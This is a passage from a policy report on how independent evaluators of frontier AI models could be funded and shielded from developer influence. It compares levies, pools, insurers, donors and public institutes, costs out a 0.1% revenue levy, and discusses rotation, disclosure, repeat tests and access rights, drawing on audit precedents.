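|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run pool | Developers pay compulsory fees to a public or publicly supervised body, which pays the evaluator | That body |
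| Industry levy | Developers pay into a joint organisation, which pays the evaluator | The joint organisation |
| Insurer | Policyholders pay premiums; the insurer pays the evaluator | The insurer |
| Customers | Buyers pay the evaluator, alone or as a group | The buyers |
| Philanthropy | Donors support the evaluator | The evaluator chooses its projects, but the developer decides whether to admit it |
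| Government evaluation | Taxpayers fund a public institute | The government |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed version of the regulator-run pool. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The fund's administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, and would spread the work by rotation or competition. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay as the evaluator completed agreed stages, with no bonus for finding more or fewer faults. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from such a fund.

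With a pool, evaluators depend on its administrator instead of the developer. If one pool provides most of their work, evaluators have a reason to avoid conclusions that the administrator dislikes. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could also pressure the administrator. Developers would no longer negotiate with each evaluator, but they could all lobby the administrator.

British financial regulation allows the choice of a reviewer to be separated from payment without a pool. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside expert's review of a firm, appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. It can also let the firm appoint the expert, which brings back some of the risk that the firm will choose a sympathetic one.

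An industry levy could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. Clothing brands similarly pay sliding-scale fees to the International Accord, which works to improve safety in textile factories. But members of a voluntary scheme can leave if they dislike its findings, and a joint organisation may avoid embarrassing the companies that set its budget.

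A single company can also fund an evaluator through a trust whose money it cannot take back. Meta set up such a trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. An AI evaluator with a similar trust would be most independent of the company in the early years and less so as the money ran out.

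Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer that pays for a test may want to keep the results from competitors, so the public could learn less than it does from a system card.

Customers make good clients for an evaluator because they want to know whether a product will fail. But if one bank pays for a thorough test and publishes it, every other bank gets the result free. The same problem may help explain why credit-rating agencies began charging bond issuers, since cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings instead of each paying for them. A group of banks could split the cost, but they would probably pay for tests of payment errors before tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

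Donations, which fund most of METR's work, let an evaluator study dangers that no customer would pay to examine. Thurnherr and colleagues write that grants suit experimental methods and let several groups repeat each other's work, though with less public accountability. But donors' priorities influence which dangers get attention. Kalkar and colleagues complain that the emerging system concentrates on catastrophes and neglects everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants.

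Government institutes can use classified information and don't need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has much less. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that developing tests is expensive for governments and does little to help private evaluators grow. Public salary limits also make it hard for institutes to compete with developers for staff, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. The government may also be a large customer of the developer being evaluated, or want that developer to beat foreign rivals.

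### What a 0.1% levy would buy

If a law charged frontier developers 0.1% of their revenue, and the companies it covered earned a total of $50 billion a year, the levy would raise $50 million a year.

| Known budget or estimated cost | Amount | What $50 million a year means in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| METR's contributions in 2024 | $13.6 million | About 3.7 times as much |
| UK AI Security Institute's annual funding | £66 million, or about $89 million | About 56% of it |
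| Basic audit (AAL-1) | $300,000 to $600,000 | About 80 to 170 audits |
| Moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) | $1 million or more | At most 50 audits |

METR's more recent commitments, described earlier, are larger than a year of this levy but may cover a longer period.

Leading developers each release a new model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the levy covers five developers at that pace, evaluators must test 30 models a year. At $1 million each, the first round of tests costs $30 million. Repeating a fifth of them, the same share as in Gujarat, costs another $6 million. This leaves $14 million of the levy for administration, new methods and investigations of accidents.

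The fund might find it harder to hire people than to pay them. At the earlier rate of $8,000 per person per week, spending $20 million of the first $30 million on staff would pay for 2,500 person-weeks. That is about 54 people working 46 weeks a year, more than METR's entire staff. Hiring them from existing evaluators would change who paid them without adding much capacity, at least until the fund had trained new people.

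A percentage levy is fairly light for small developers. A developer with $500 million in revenue pays $500,000, about the price of a basic audit. But if one company earns $30 billion of the $50 billion, it provides 60% of the fund, and it could threaten to leave if the levy is voluntary. A compulsory levy prevents it from withholding the money after a bad report, though it could still lobby to lower the rate.

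### Safeguards when the developer still pays

Disclosing fees and other business is the cheapest safeguard, but it can give readers too much confidence. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this interest inflated their advice more than those who did not have to, and the people they advised did not fully correct for the inflation. An insurer that knows Northlight paid Calder still has to guess how much the payment affected the report.

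Limiting the other services that evaluators can sell would remove some conflicts of interest that disclosure only reveals. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Under such a rule, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and helping businesses use Claude, and AIUC could not help a company prepare for the tests that AIUC runs. The studies described earlier on auditors' fees for other services had mixed results, so the case for a ban rests partly on caution. A ban would also make evaluators more dependent on evaluation fees, which could be a serious problem for a small firm.

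Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving from a developer to an evaluator or the reverse. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of a developer may hold shares they can't yet sell, so a waiting period alone may not remove their financial interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that keeps evaluators off a project if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company. However, evaluators need to hire people who have built frontier models, and a long ban on returning to a developer might discourage them from joining.

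Rotating evaluators gives them less reason to please a client, because they know the relationship will end. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied Chinese companies that had to change the partner in charge of their audit. Auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first year. Departing partners have good reason to be careful, because a successor will soon read their files.

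Rotation was not enough in Gujarat, where the old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could still expect work from other plants. In the United States, three former heads of the financial markets regulator told Congress they supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform. For AI, changing only the lead evaluator every few years would be cheaper than changing the whole organisation.

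A contract can also make it harder for a developer to punish an evaluator. It could require the developer to pay the full fee even if it ends the work early, and to publish its reasons for not renewing. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account. Meta's trust goes further by requiring separate trustees to consent before anyone ends an Oversight Board member's contract. None of these terms guarantees the evaluator another contract, but a developer that dropped an evaluator after a harsh report would have to explain why publicly.

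### Repeat tests and oversight of evaluators

A second evaluation can reveal mistakes as well as bias. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their chances are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But evaluators with similar methods tend to miss the same things. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the flaw

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 19.5%

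of the time. A second evaluator is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share that system's blind spots. This matters more as evaluators give more of their analysis to AI agents.

The developer also has to keep the tested version available, because otherwise a difference between the two results may only reflect an update. Someone other than the developer should decide which evaluations to repeat. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat evaluations from a protected reserve, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto them.

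After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors of listed companies. It reviews a sample of each audit firm's work and can fine or ban the firm. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and they pay the PCAOB a separate fee for overseeing them.

Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that did not allow its inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. These differences appeared only after inspections began. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

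Inspections also have to lead to consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a related test in Gujarat that raised government inspections of plants from about two to about four a year. Inspectors reported more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this is because several steps still separated an inspection from any punishment.

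Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Its inspectors would need the evaluator's raw results and the developer's confidential evidence, so contracts would have to let them see both. The inspectors would also need much the same skills as the evaluators they inspect, which would put more pressure on a very small workforce.

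### Why evaluators and access limit random assignment

The Gujarat experiment had 42 participating audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more auditors wanted to join than the researchers needed. The firms all made the same kinds of measurement, but AI evaluators are much less interchangeable. SecureBio's experience with viruses would not help it much in testing for deception, as Apollo Research does, so an administrator would have to draw evaluators from a separate list for each risk.

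Suppose five evaluators can test for deception. If two are working inside rival developers and a third has staff with shares in the company being evaluated, only two remain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported a proposed ban on working inside two developers at once, which would make such shortages more common. If the remaining two use different methods, the result could also depend on which one is drawn at random. The administrator could reduce this problem by requiring a common set of core tests and leaving each evaluator time for its own.

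Choosing evaluators by random draw also does little about the personal ties described earlier. Kalkar and colleagues also cite concerns that evaluators and developers' employees think about AI risk in similar ways. Training people from other fields as evaluators would help increase both the independence and the number of evaluators, but it would take time.

Changing who pays evaluators also can't make a developer give them access. In Gujarat, about 70% of plants submitted an audit each year under the new system, close to the share under the old one, even though the regulator could close plants that didn't. Frontier developers face far weaker penalties, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe their models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

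Public money alone does not solve this. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which delayed later audits. Refusing a fee does not guarantee publication either, since Anthropic previously had the right to veto METR's unpaid reviews.

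*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives its highest grade for auditor independence only when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable access rights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that auditors need enough data and computing power. A fund could pay for the computing power, but it could not give auditors access to an unreleased model if the developer refused to share it.

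Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator make binding decisions on access, after the developer has had a chance to offer other evidence. If important evidence were still missing, the evaluator could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence". An insurer or customer could then refuse to treat the evaluation as a pass, so a developer would gain less from withholding records.
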